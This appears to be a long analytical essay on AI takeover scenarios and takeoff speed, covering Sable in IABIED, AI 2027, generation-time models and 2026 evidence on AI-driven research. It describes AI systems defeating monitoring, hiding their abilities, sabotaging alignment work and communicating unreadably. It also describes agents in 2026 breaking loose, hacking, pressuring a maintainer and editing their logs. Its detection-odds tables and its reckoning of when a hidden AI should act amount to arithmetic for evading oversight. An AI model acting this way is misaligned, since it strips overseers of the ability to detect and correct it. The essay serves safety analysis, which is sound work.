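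The main change from the 2000s stories is the order of events. In those stories the AI improved itself, invented molecular machinery and used it to gain power over the world. Sable first gains power by ordinary means, such as money, persuasion, a disease and robots from human factories, and only then improves itself and invents the machinery. The ordinary means take months or years, and Sable's speed of thought does little to shorten them, because they depend on how fast people and physical things move. Companies need time to release products, patients take months to die and factories have to build robots one after another.

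Readers have disagreed about how much this reordering matters. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier wrote that fast takeoff plays a major role in the Sable chapters. Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that nothing like an intelligence explosion happens until the AI has full control of the planet. The molecular machinery also appears only after that point, and from a human point of view it makes no difference to the outcome. Harms added that the authors arranged the story this way to show that their argument needed neither development.

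Harms is right about the sequence. Collier accepted in the comments that her review had overstated the point about an intelligence explosion. But she maintained that the story still begins with a sudden jump, because Sable wakes up overnight with the ability and desire to escape, then takes over within months. On the first night it also finds a way of thinking that both makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring.

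Another participant in the discussion thought the jump was less strange than it looked. Earlier models in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining, and Sable was the first clever enough to succeed. He compared its three new features to the advances between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, which included learning to use tools and reason step by step before answering. He still expected reality to be somewhat smoother, and placed the story at about the 80th percentile of weirdness given current trends.

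The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a largely sympathetic review, also found the overnight jump hard to accept. The reviewer agreed that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but thought the book was weakest where it argued that a laboratory might stumble into one overnight. The review describes the AI as already superintelligent when it releases the virus. But in the story, Sable at that point is clever enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still cannot redesign itself, and its great leap in intelligence comes more than two years later.

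The jump makes it difficult to give Sable a single capability gain time. Becoming able to defeat humanity could have taken as little as one night, since afterwards Sable mainly lacked resources. Becoming able to produce decades' worth of technology quickly, which is what Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" referred to in 2008, took three years. Nearly all of that time passed before the self-improvement began, after which Sable gained the remaining capability about as fast as the AIs in the older stories did.

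### Why the authors chose this pace

On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, among plausible scenarios". In a faster version, Galvanic would have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, Sable would have found this easy, and the story would have gone straight from the opening of its first chapter to the superintelligence of its last. They consider this version entirely plausible, but they worried that readers would find it less believable.

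The book gives the morning of 6 August 1945, when the world learned that an atomic bomb had fallen on Japan, as an example of a real technological leap. The news was sudden, but the bomb had taken about three years of secret work, so the example fits the slow version of the story at least as well as the fast one.

Their explanation on the website is mainly about what readers would understand and believe, while Harms's was about what the argument needs. The two reasons are compatible, and neither involves a new estimate of how fast an AI would improve itself, so the three years are poor evidence that the authors now expect a slower takeoff. But the three years do commit the authors to the view that an AI could defeat humanity without a rapid intelligence explosion, if it could stay hidden long enough.

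In *Why did you pick this setup?*, the authors say they set the story as early as possible because the near future is easier to write about, and that they are uncertain when such a situation will arise. According to the website's list of questions about the story, they made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge.

### What they predict and what they do not

*Resources for Part II* says that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Each turn of the plot may be plausible, but a path of many such turns is unlikely as a whole. If a story has ten turns and each has an 80% chance of going as described, the chance that all ten do is only about 11%.

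They do predict the outcome. In the coda they compare humanity to a person playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. It is easy to predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. They likewise expect humanity to lose to a superintelligence, whatever the details, if companies and countries keep racing to build one.

One story cannot establish this, because it follows only one path. The authors acknowledge this limit and say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story that ends well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

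The website describes other beginnings with very different speeds. In one, progress stalls for years and people decide that AI was a bubble, until researchers find a better algorithm about a decade later. In another, there is never a breakthrough. AI gradually spreads through the economy, and people patch its faults as they appear. It could take many years for AIs to become capable of pushing humans aside by acting together, and nobody would notice the day they reached that point.

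The book mentions further variations, which Harms quotes. In one, thousands of superhuman AIs might wait until they could win by force, which would make the hidden period long and the open takeover short. In another, Galvanic might notice something wrong and alert the government. Officials might be cautious, and some time might pass before foreign spies stole a copy and more reckless people ran it. The danger would then be public knowledge well before the takeover.

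Real AI agents have since behaved in some of the ways Sable does early on. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) recount in their anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, how AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies. The agents worked together to gain resources and internet access, much as Sable's copies do. Unlike Sable, they did not stay secret for long, and OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July.

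The authors are more confident in the technology of the final chapter than in the timetable that leads up to it. On the website, they call the ending their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". In that ending, the superintelligence probably kills the remaining humans deliberately. Otherwise, they die as a side effect of its building work, when its fusion reactors heat the Earth until the oceans boil or its solar panels block the sunlight. The authors don't say how long this takes.

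## Takeover through automated AI research

In most of the newer accounts of a fast takeoff, the AI works at an AI company and helps build the model that will replace it, rather than rewriting its own program. It starts as an assistant to human researchers and later becomes a workforce of many thousands of copies. Sable put off improving itself because a successor might not share its goals. In the automated research stories, the company orders the improvement, so the AI has much less say in when it happens.

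### From one program to a laboratory

Researchers cannot edit a neural network's weights by hand, so they improve it by changing how it is trained. They think of a change, try it on small models and write the code to run it on thousands of chips. They then combine the changes that work in a large training run, which can last for months, and test the new model. An AI can do some of these jobs while people do the rest.

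Training a large model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so when training ends, the company can use the same chips to run a great many copies, all equally skilled and able to work around the clock. As soon as a model is good enough to replace a researcher, the company gains something like a huge new research department.

The new department soon runs short of other things. It needs chips to test its ideas, and some experiments have to finish before anyone can plan the next. Economists often describe work that needs several inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the inputs multiply each other. If labour and computing power matter equally, it looks like this:

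Speed of research = labour^½ × computing power for experiments^½

Under one formula, with no extra chips, 100 times the labour makes research 10 times as fast, and 10,000 times the labour makes it 100 times as fast. Other formulas give smaller speedups and cap them no matter how much labour is added.

### The laboratory in AI 2027

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which makes its models good at AI research to stay ahead of its rivals. At each stage, the authors estimate how much faster OpenBrain finds better algorithms than its human researchers would alone.

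| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Algorithmic progress compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, an assistant for programmers | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman programmer | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | 50 times |

In March 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. AI 2027 equates these to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed, or 1.5 million programmers. This only quadruples the pace of research, because programming is just one part of the work and chips for experiments are scarce. The pace rises to fifty times the rate of humans working without AI when Agent-4 is also better than people at choosing what to try. Its 300,000 copies think about fifty times as fast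 as a human, so each does about a year of thinking every week.

A companion forecast converts such speed-ups into dates. It estimates how long each step would take if humans did all the research without more computing power, then divides by the speed-up. It estimates that humans would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a vastly better one, and another 95 years to reach superintelligence in every field. At 25 times human speed, 19 years of research takes nine months, and at 250 times it takes less than one month. Because the speed-up keeps growing, more than a century of human research fits into a few months, and OpenBrain has a superintelligence by the end of 2027. The result depends on the 19-year and 95-year figures, which are guesses about research that nobody has done.

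OpenBrain's models gradually become misaligned. Agent-3 flatters people and sometimes hides its failures, but it is not plotting against anyone. Agent-4 wants to keep succeeding at its work and pushing AI forward, and it regards the company's rules as a nuisance. When OpenBrain assigns it to design Agent-5 and make it safe, it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead, and it deliberately does poor work on research that might expose it. Its copies communicate in vectors that people cannot read. The researchers still find a clue when they add random noise to Agent-4 and it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been sabotaging them.

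A whistleblower leaks the evidence in October, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to carry on. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee slows down and shuts Agent-4 off. OpenBrain then builds new models whose reasoning people can follow, which leads to a superintelligence that obeys the committee. In the other, the committee continues because it fears China. Agent-5 wins the government's trust and later settles the rivalry with China through a treaty that really serves the two countries' AIs. Robots take over more and more of the economy, and in mid-2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. Critics have disputed the plausibility of this ending.

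The capability gain in this story takes about three months, from Agent-4 in September 2027 to superintelligence in December. That is several times longer than Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours", but much closer to that than to Sable's three years. The rest of the story moves far more slowly. The takeover begins with Agent-4's sabotage, and the killing starts nearly three years later. Humans lose the ability to stop the takeover at some unspecified point in between.

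Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, had told a similar story two months earlier in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*. In it, a company called OpenEye uses a model called U3 to do its AI research. U3 reasons in a form people cannot read. It conceals its goals, gains control of the computers it runs on and gets copies of itself out of the company. It then helps cause a war between the United States and China and releases engineered pathogens, while people working for it build the industry it needs. A small number of humans survive in places that U3 controls. The two years in the title start with AI at roughly its early 2025 level, so they include a period of ordinary progress before U3 exists.

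Kokotajlo and his colleagues presented 2027 as an uncertain date. His median estimate for AGI had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and in November 2025 he was saying "around 2030". At the end of that year, the AI Futures Project published a new model that put the full automation of coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence at about 2034. The dates were later mainly because the forecasters now expected less help from AI in the years before coding was fully automated. The new figures also implied a longer takeoff than in the scenario, where it takes only nine months to get from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence. In April 2026, after a period of faster progress, Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.

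### Generation time

The length of such a takeoff depends on how many rounds of improvement it needs and how long each round lasts, and the philosopher Toby Ord works out the consequences in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In Yudkowsky's growth equation, an AI benefits from each improvement immediately, but a laboratory has to build each improvement before benefiting from it, so its progress comes in steps.

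Suppose each round takes half as long as the one before. If the first round lasts 3 days, the total is

3 + 1½ + ¾ + … = 6 days

however many rounds there are. If the first round lasts 3 months, the total is 6 months. By the end of that time the AI has gone through infinitely many rounds, so its capability can rise without limit even if each round adds the same small amount. Yudkowsky's calculation from the 1990s, in which computing power became infinite after three years, has the same form.

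The example also suggests why the newer stories are slower. A seed AI might test a change to its own code within days, while a laboratory might need about three months to train its next model. Even if both follow the same curve, the laboratory takes thirty times as long, so a four-week takeoff would stretch to more than two years.

If every round takes 3 months, ten rounds take 30 months, and capability stays finite at every date. The table compares this with three ways the rounds might get shorter. In all four cases, each round is assumed to double the AI's capability, so ten rounds multiply it by about a thousand.

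| How the generation time changes after a first round of 3 months | Time for ten rounds | Infinite growth by a fixed date? |
|---|---|---|
| It halves every round | 6 months, less about 4 hours | Yes, after 6 months |
| It halves until it reaches one week, then stays there | 7 months | No |
| It shrinks to a half, a third, a quarter of the first round, and so on | 9 months | No |
| It stays at 3 months | 30 months | No |

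In the third row, the generation time falls towards zero, but too slowly. More than 1,600 rounds would fit into two years, yet the total time grows without limit as rounds are added. Ord proves that, in general, growth becomes infinite by a fixed date only if the generation times add up to a finite sum and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Even enormous gains in each round are therefore not enough if the generation times shrink too slowly.

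Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. A successor to the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades to develop, and a better method for the main stage of training takes months. An AI can take only seconds to improve its scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools, but this changes only a small part of the system. He thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI replaced human labour, then settle at a high but steady percentage rate, and finally flatten out near some limit.

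A minimum generation time makes infinite growth impossible, but it may do little to slow a takeover. In the table, a one-week minimum delays the thousandfold gain by about a month. An AI needs only enough capability to defeat humanity, and it might reach that level long before its progress slowed. Ord himself warns that research running at a constant ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

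### How quick and how large

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated the size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the point where AI can do all AI research and assume that the number of chips then stays the same, so all further progress has to come from better software. An AI that runs twice as efficiently does twice as much work on the same chips, and this work goes into the next improvement.

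Whether the process speeds up depends on r, the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. Ten doublings then take about 25 months if r is 0.8, ten months if it is 1, about six if it is 1.2 and a little over three if it is 2.

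Nobody knows r well, so Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They assumed that software progress would speed up by a factor of 2 to 32 when AI took over the research, and roughly estimated how far software could improve before it reached its limits. They then ran the model many times with different values from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, AI advanced more in under a year than it would in three years at the recent pace. In about 20%, it advanced more in under a year than it would in ten.

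Even the faster of these outcomes is not a foom in days. It is also unclear whether three or ten years of progress would enable an AI to defeat humanity, because the model measures efficiency and not what an AI can do with it. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of AI labour more than of intelligence. He calls it something of a lower bound because AIs could work on becoming smarter as well as more efficient. But he notes that a vast increase in efficiency might not produce an AI that excels at tasks with no clear right answer.

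Sceptics mostly object that experiments need chips. If labour cannot replace computing power, a fixed number of chips would stop the explosion early, however many AI researchers the company ran on them. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested whether labour can replace computing power, using a decade of data from four AI companies. They found that it could do so easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for experiments needing more computing power as the leading models grew. They had too little data to tell which version was right.

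Retraining is a smaller obstacle in Forethought's analysis than in Cannell's, because a company can use an efficiency gain to train the same model faster instead of training a better one in the same time. Ord discusses a version of this idea by Daniel Eth and Davidson, in which AIs keep shortening the training of their successors. Like them, he expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. He also doubts that anyone could tell from r alone whether an explosion would continue, because a few years of measurements are weak evidence of how the returns will change at much higher levels.

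### AI researchers at the end of 2026

By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of AI research. A common measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks the model completes 50% of the time. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that time horizons on largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best public models had reached 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

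The models did less well where success was a matter of judgement. In one test, METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A laboratory run by AIs would need this kind of judgement to decide which problems are worth its limited computing power.

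Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although the company said this almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported getting about four times as much done with AI as without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a best guess of only about 1.55 times for the speed-up in labour, with low confidence.

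Anthropic's tests show the same difference between carrying out research and directing it. One test asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another test, Anthropic asked Claude to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

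Claude can also run whole projects within limits that people set. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open AI safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

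OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the total working time of the company's AI agents in mid-August at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The company also reported that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But a person had to step in at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

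OpenAI released further figures in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run trained models. Finishing about half of the research tasks corresponds to a time horizon of a few hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The difference is not surprising, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, while a researcher's requests may be vague or even impossible.

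If both measures grew at the same rate, a tenfold gap would be a lag of only about a year, because METR's figure increases tenfold in a year. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they grow at different rates. He calculates that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but if the difference lasts, task lengths on benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will be able to run a laboratory.

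### How far research had sped up

A more direct measure is the pace at which new models improve. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used Anthropic's internal data and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusion about the cause.

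Other causes are possible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. These models learn to work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress without any AI doing research, and it helps most with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

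If AI is the main cause, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. If better methods and greater computing power normally contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. The square-root formula implies that tripling the speed of research without extra chips takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for other splits between the two contributions and gets a range of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

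The pace surprised many forecasters. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent prediction record, gave 8%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a doubling in 2026 is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. That scenario counts only better algorithms, so the closest match for METR's finding is the point where algorithmic progress triples. OpenBrain reaches that point in January 2027, about three months after METR's assessment.

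Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Better models speed up the researchers, who then build still better models sooner. But the argument that raised her estimate to ten also suggests that this would be harder. If discoveries keep getting more difficult, the labour AI provides must keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old rate, and must grow faster still to accelerate it. Progress has doubled in speed despite the shortage of computing power, but this doesn't show how the balance will change once AI does all the research.

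Capability gain time begins when AI matches human AI researchers. In late 2026 people still chose the research directions at Anthropic and OpenAI, so these figures don't measure it. They are evidence about how fast an AI might be improving when that period begins. *AI 2027* starts its last and fastest stretch with research already well above the human pace, and the evidence from Anthropic supports that starting point. In the older stories, most of the acceleration came after the AI had matched human researchers.

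The end of the period is harder to estimate. A model can become excellent at training other models without learning to deceive governments or run a biological laboratory, and time horizons on software tasks do not measure those abilities. Ord adds that a time horizon could in principle become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task tested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

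Developers can also lengthen a round of improvement on purpose. After its agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. In August it restricted its new model, Astra, because of signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Within a week the computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models. OpenAI imposed both restrictions after noticing warning signs, and an AI that hid its abilities would not have given it this reason to slow down.

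## Staying hidden for hours or for years

An AI that takes over in a few hours hardly needs to hide, because it would win before people could understand what was happening, agree on a response and carry it out. A takeover that lasts three years gives people much longer to notice, and it fails if they notice and act in time. But moving fast can also expose an AI, since a sudden run of brilliant discoveries would make people look at it more closely. It might therefore prefer to advance slowly, though it would then have to avoid suspicion for longer.

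### From a week of secrecy to the "treacherous turn"

The AIs in Yudkowsky's 2008 stories do little hiding. The AI in *Hard Takeoff* spreads across the internet in minutes. The AI in his *Global Risk* chapter has to fool only a few people, for about a week, while it gets its proteins made. Neither has to pass for a harmless product over many months. Secrecy became a serious problem for the argument only when Hanson asked what would happen if the takeoff lasted two years.

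Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a takeover in four phases. Researchers build a seed AI, the AI improves itself, it prepares in secret, and finally it acts openly. While it prepares, the AI hides how capable it has become and pretends to be cooperative. It acts openly once it is so strong that secrecy no longer matters. Sable's task is harder and lasts longer, because it has to deceive people for about three years before it can redesign itself, whereas Bostrom's AI is already superintelligent when it starts to deceive them.

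The same book introduced the "treacherous turn". A weak AI with bad goals has reason to behave well, because its developers would otherwise shut it down or change it. Once it is strong enough to win, that reason disappears and it turns on them. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of good goals, since an AI waiting for its chance behaves just like one with good goals. Bostrom worried that people would see AIs become safer as they became smarter and expect this to continue.

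In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, gave a numerical example of why an AI might wait. He imagined an AI that wants to destroy humanity and has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months. It suspects that it would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could do this. If humans would switch it off once they learned how close it was, its best strategy is to wait a year while pretending to be less intelligent than it is. To everyone else, AI would seem to progress more slowly than expected and then leap ahead overnight.

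In this example a smooth rise in ability looks like a foom because the AI hides most of the rise. Hiding would also undermine one of the main advantages of a slow takeoff. Alexander explains that gradual progress should give people time to test AIs slightly below human level, see how they respond and involve governments. The tests would mislead them if the AI was underperforming on purpose.

The argument for waiting assumes that the AI will keep growing. A model that expected its company to replace it within three months might act early, even with poor odds. Sable and Agent-4, the hidden plotter in *AI 2027*, both deal with the risk of replacement by influencing their successors.

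### The odds of keeping a long secret

Suppose that humans have a 10% chance of discovering the AI's plans in any given month, and that discovery always stops it. The chance that it is still hidden after t months is

0.9^t

The table compares this with two other monthly chances of discovery.

| Time the AI must stay hidden | 1% a month | 10% a month | 50% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 99.97% | 99.7% | 98% |
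| One week | 99.8% | 98% | 85% |
| Six months | 94% | 53% | 2% |
| One year | 89% | 28% | 0.02% |
| Three years | 70% | 2% | Almost zero |

A takeover that lasts one day will usually stay secret even if humans are very good at spotting such attempts, so the early stories could largely ignore detection. For an even chance of staying hidden for three years, an AI would need a less than 2% chance of being caught each month.

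But Sable needs less than three years of secrecy to win, because humans lose the ability to stop it between five months and a year after its release. With a 10% chance of discovery each month, Sable would have a 59% chance of staying hidden for five months and a 28% chance of staying hidden for a year.

The 2% figure for three years also depends heavily on its assumptions. Discovery may not lead to action, because officials may disbelieve the evidence or fear falling behind a rival, as the committee does in one ending of *AI 2027*. The monthly risk may also fall as the AI gains money, allies and control over what people see, and nobody knows what that risk is at the start. Each of the changes below, made on its own, greatly raises the AI's chances.

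| Assumption | Chance that nobody has stopped the AI after three years |
|---|---|
| The risk is 10% every month and discovery always stops the AI | 2% |
| Only one discovery in four leads to effective action | 40% |
| The risk starts at 10% and shrinks by a tenth of itself each month | 37% |
| The risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19% every month | 35% |

In the third case, the AI has about a 36% chance of never giving itself away. In the last case, the average risk of detection is still 10% a month, but nearly all the AI's chance of success comes from the possibility that humans are much worse at catching it than they think.

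Other changes would help the humans. As a plot grows, it involves more people, machines and transactions that might expose it. Ten separate operations that each carry a 1% monthly risk of exposure together carry a monthly risk of nearly 10%. Humans may also get better at detecting plots, especially with the help of other AIs. But they have to stop every attempt. If fifty AIs independently attempted a three-year takeover, each with a 2% chance of staying hidden, the chance that at least one stayed hidden would be roughly two in three. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because the first discovery would probably make people search much harder for the rest.

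The same arithmetic limits the case for waiting. At a 10% monthly risk of discovery, the AI in Alexander's example has only a 28% chance of remaining undiscovered for the year it needs. Even if it were then certain to win, it should act at once if its present chance of winning is above 28%. At a 1% monthly risk, it should wait unless its present chance is above 89%. With a 10% monthly risk, another month of waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the AI's chance of winning by more than a ninth, for example from 45% to over 50%. A fast-growing AI's chance easily rises by that much at first, but it cannot exceed 100%, so at some point the AI gains more by acting. Better detection might therefore make a takeover attempt come sooner, while the AI is weaker and more likely to fail.

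### Sable's unproved theorem

On its first night, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back because the proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants", in the book's words as quoted by AI in Context. In 2014, Bostrom had used the same problem to illustrate a much more conspicuous danger, an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to find a proof.

An Anthropic model openly proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That August, the company's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had reported an earlier failure. A staff member had asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the problem. Claude did not find a proof, but an unreleased research version improved a long-standing result on a related problem.

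Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that he had worked with an unreleased model. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work to the right setting and that Claude had then "far outpaced" him. His timeline of the work ends on 16 November, only four days before the announcement. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the day after the announcement.

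The model that found this proof evidently did not follow Sable's strategy on this problem. If it had, the attempt would have failed, and its developers might have learned nothing from the failure. No one can tell from a failed attempt alone whether an AI was unable or unwilling to succeed, so the unsuccessful attempt in August is, in principle, ambiguous. Claude was much more likely unable to find a proof then, since AI mathematics advanced very quickly in the following months and an expert guided the later work.

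A successful proof is also weak evidence about whether the same model holds back on other tasks, or whether other models do. An AI that hides some of its abilities might still prove a theorem if its developers already knew it was close to doing so.

The proof attracted the kind of attention Sable wanted to avoid. Yudkowsky called the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is not weapons-grade but is made by a process that may lead to weapons-grade material. He expected the methods to work for anything that can be tested reliably, including making AI better at building AI. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of them rarely update their predictions, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Even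 so, people badly underestimated what AI could do, and there was no sign that an AI had deceived them.

In the book, Sable acquires its mathematical genius and the cunning to plan a takeover on the same night. The real model's success shows only the mathematical genius. Williams points out that the ability to prove such a theorem may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. Snider (2026) argues in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that superhuman research arrived before AI could act independently across the real world, and he considers this order lucky for safety. Yudkowsky's prediction about AI research could still come true, but being good at AI research is different from being good at deceiving people for months. Nor is the normal life that followed the proof evidence against the book's story, in which life also goes on as usual until the pandemic.

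### How humans caught AI agents in 2026

More direct evidence about hiding comes from tests that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them. These occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

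In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code anyway, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a testing system and ended all the runs within an hour. An AI with a 10% monthly risk of discovery would stay hidden for three days about 99% of the time. The quick discovery suggests that agents like these are much easier to catch than that AI, though one case is not enough to estimate a rate.

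AISI concluded that these agents were trying to complete the task it had set. They were not trying to keep a long-term secret, and one of them left public messages inviting other agents to collaborate. Some of the deception was deliberate, but it served an immediate purpose. AISI could not be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It also said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. General security monitoring caught the activity only afterwards, because AISI had no system for watching the runs live.

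*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up that AISI published in October, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the software project. The original report attributed the attempt partly to the task. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But in some runs it acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed.

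An earlier incident went unnoticed for much longer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. An outside company had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet although its instructions described an offline simulation. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of such tests. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The records had existed all along, but people hadn't looked in the right place, so the incident stayed hidden without the AI needing to conceal anything.

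Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others as serious. No team of people could read that many records, but the result depends on Claude reporting honestly on other Claude models' behaviour. A conspiracy among copies, like the one in Sable's story, would undermine this kind of check.

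In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), David Rein of METR says that current AIs still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. In recent incidents, they left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and computer logs. Rein warns that these records help only if the AI cannot tamper with them, and wants developers to protect them as carefully as any other critical security system.

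He also points to a case at OpenAI where automatic monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. This would be an excellent response to a plot that takes months, but in the fastest of the older stories the AI might already have taken over by then.

The public may find out much later than the developer. After the OpenAI breakout of May 2026, outsiders got no account of it until the end of July. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, they learned only in August that things had been much worse than that account implied. If stopping an AI requires a government or rival companies to act, the hidden period ends when they find out, which may be months after the developer does.

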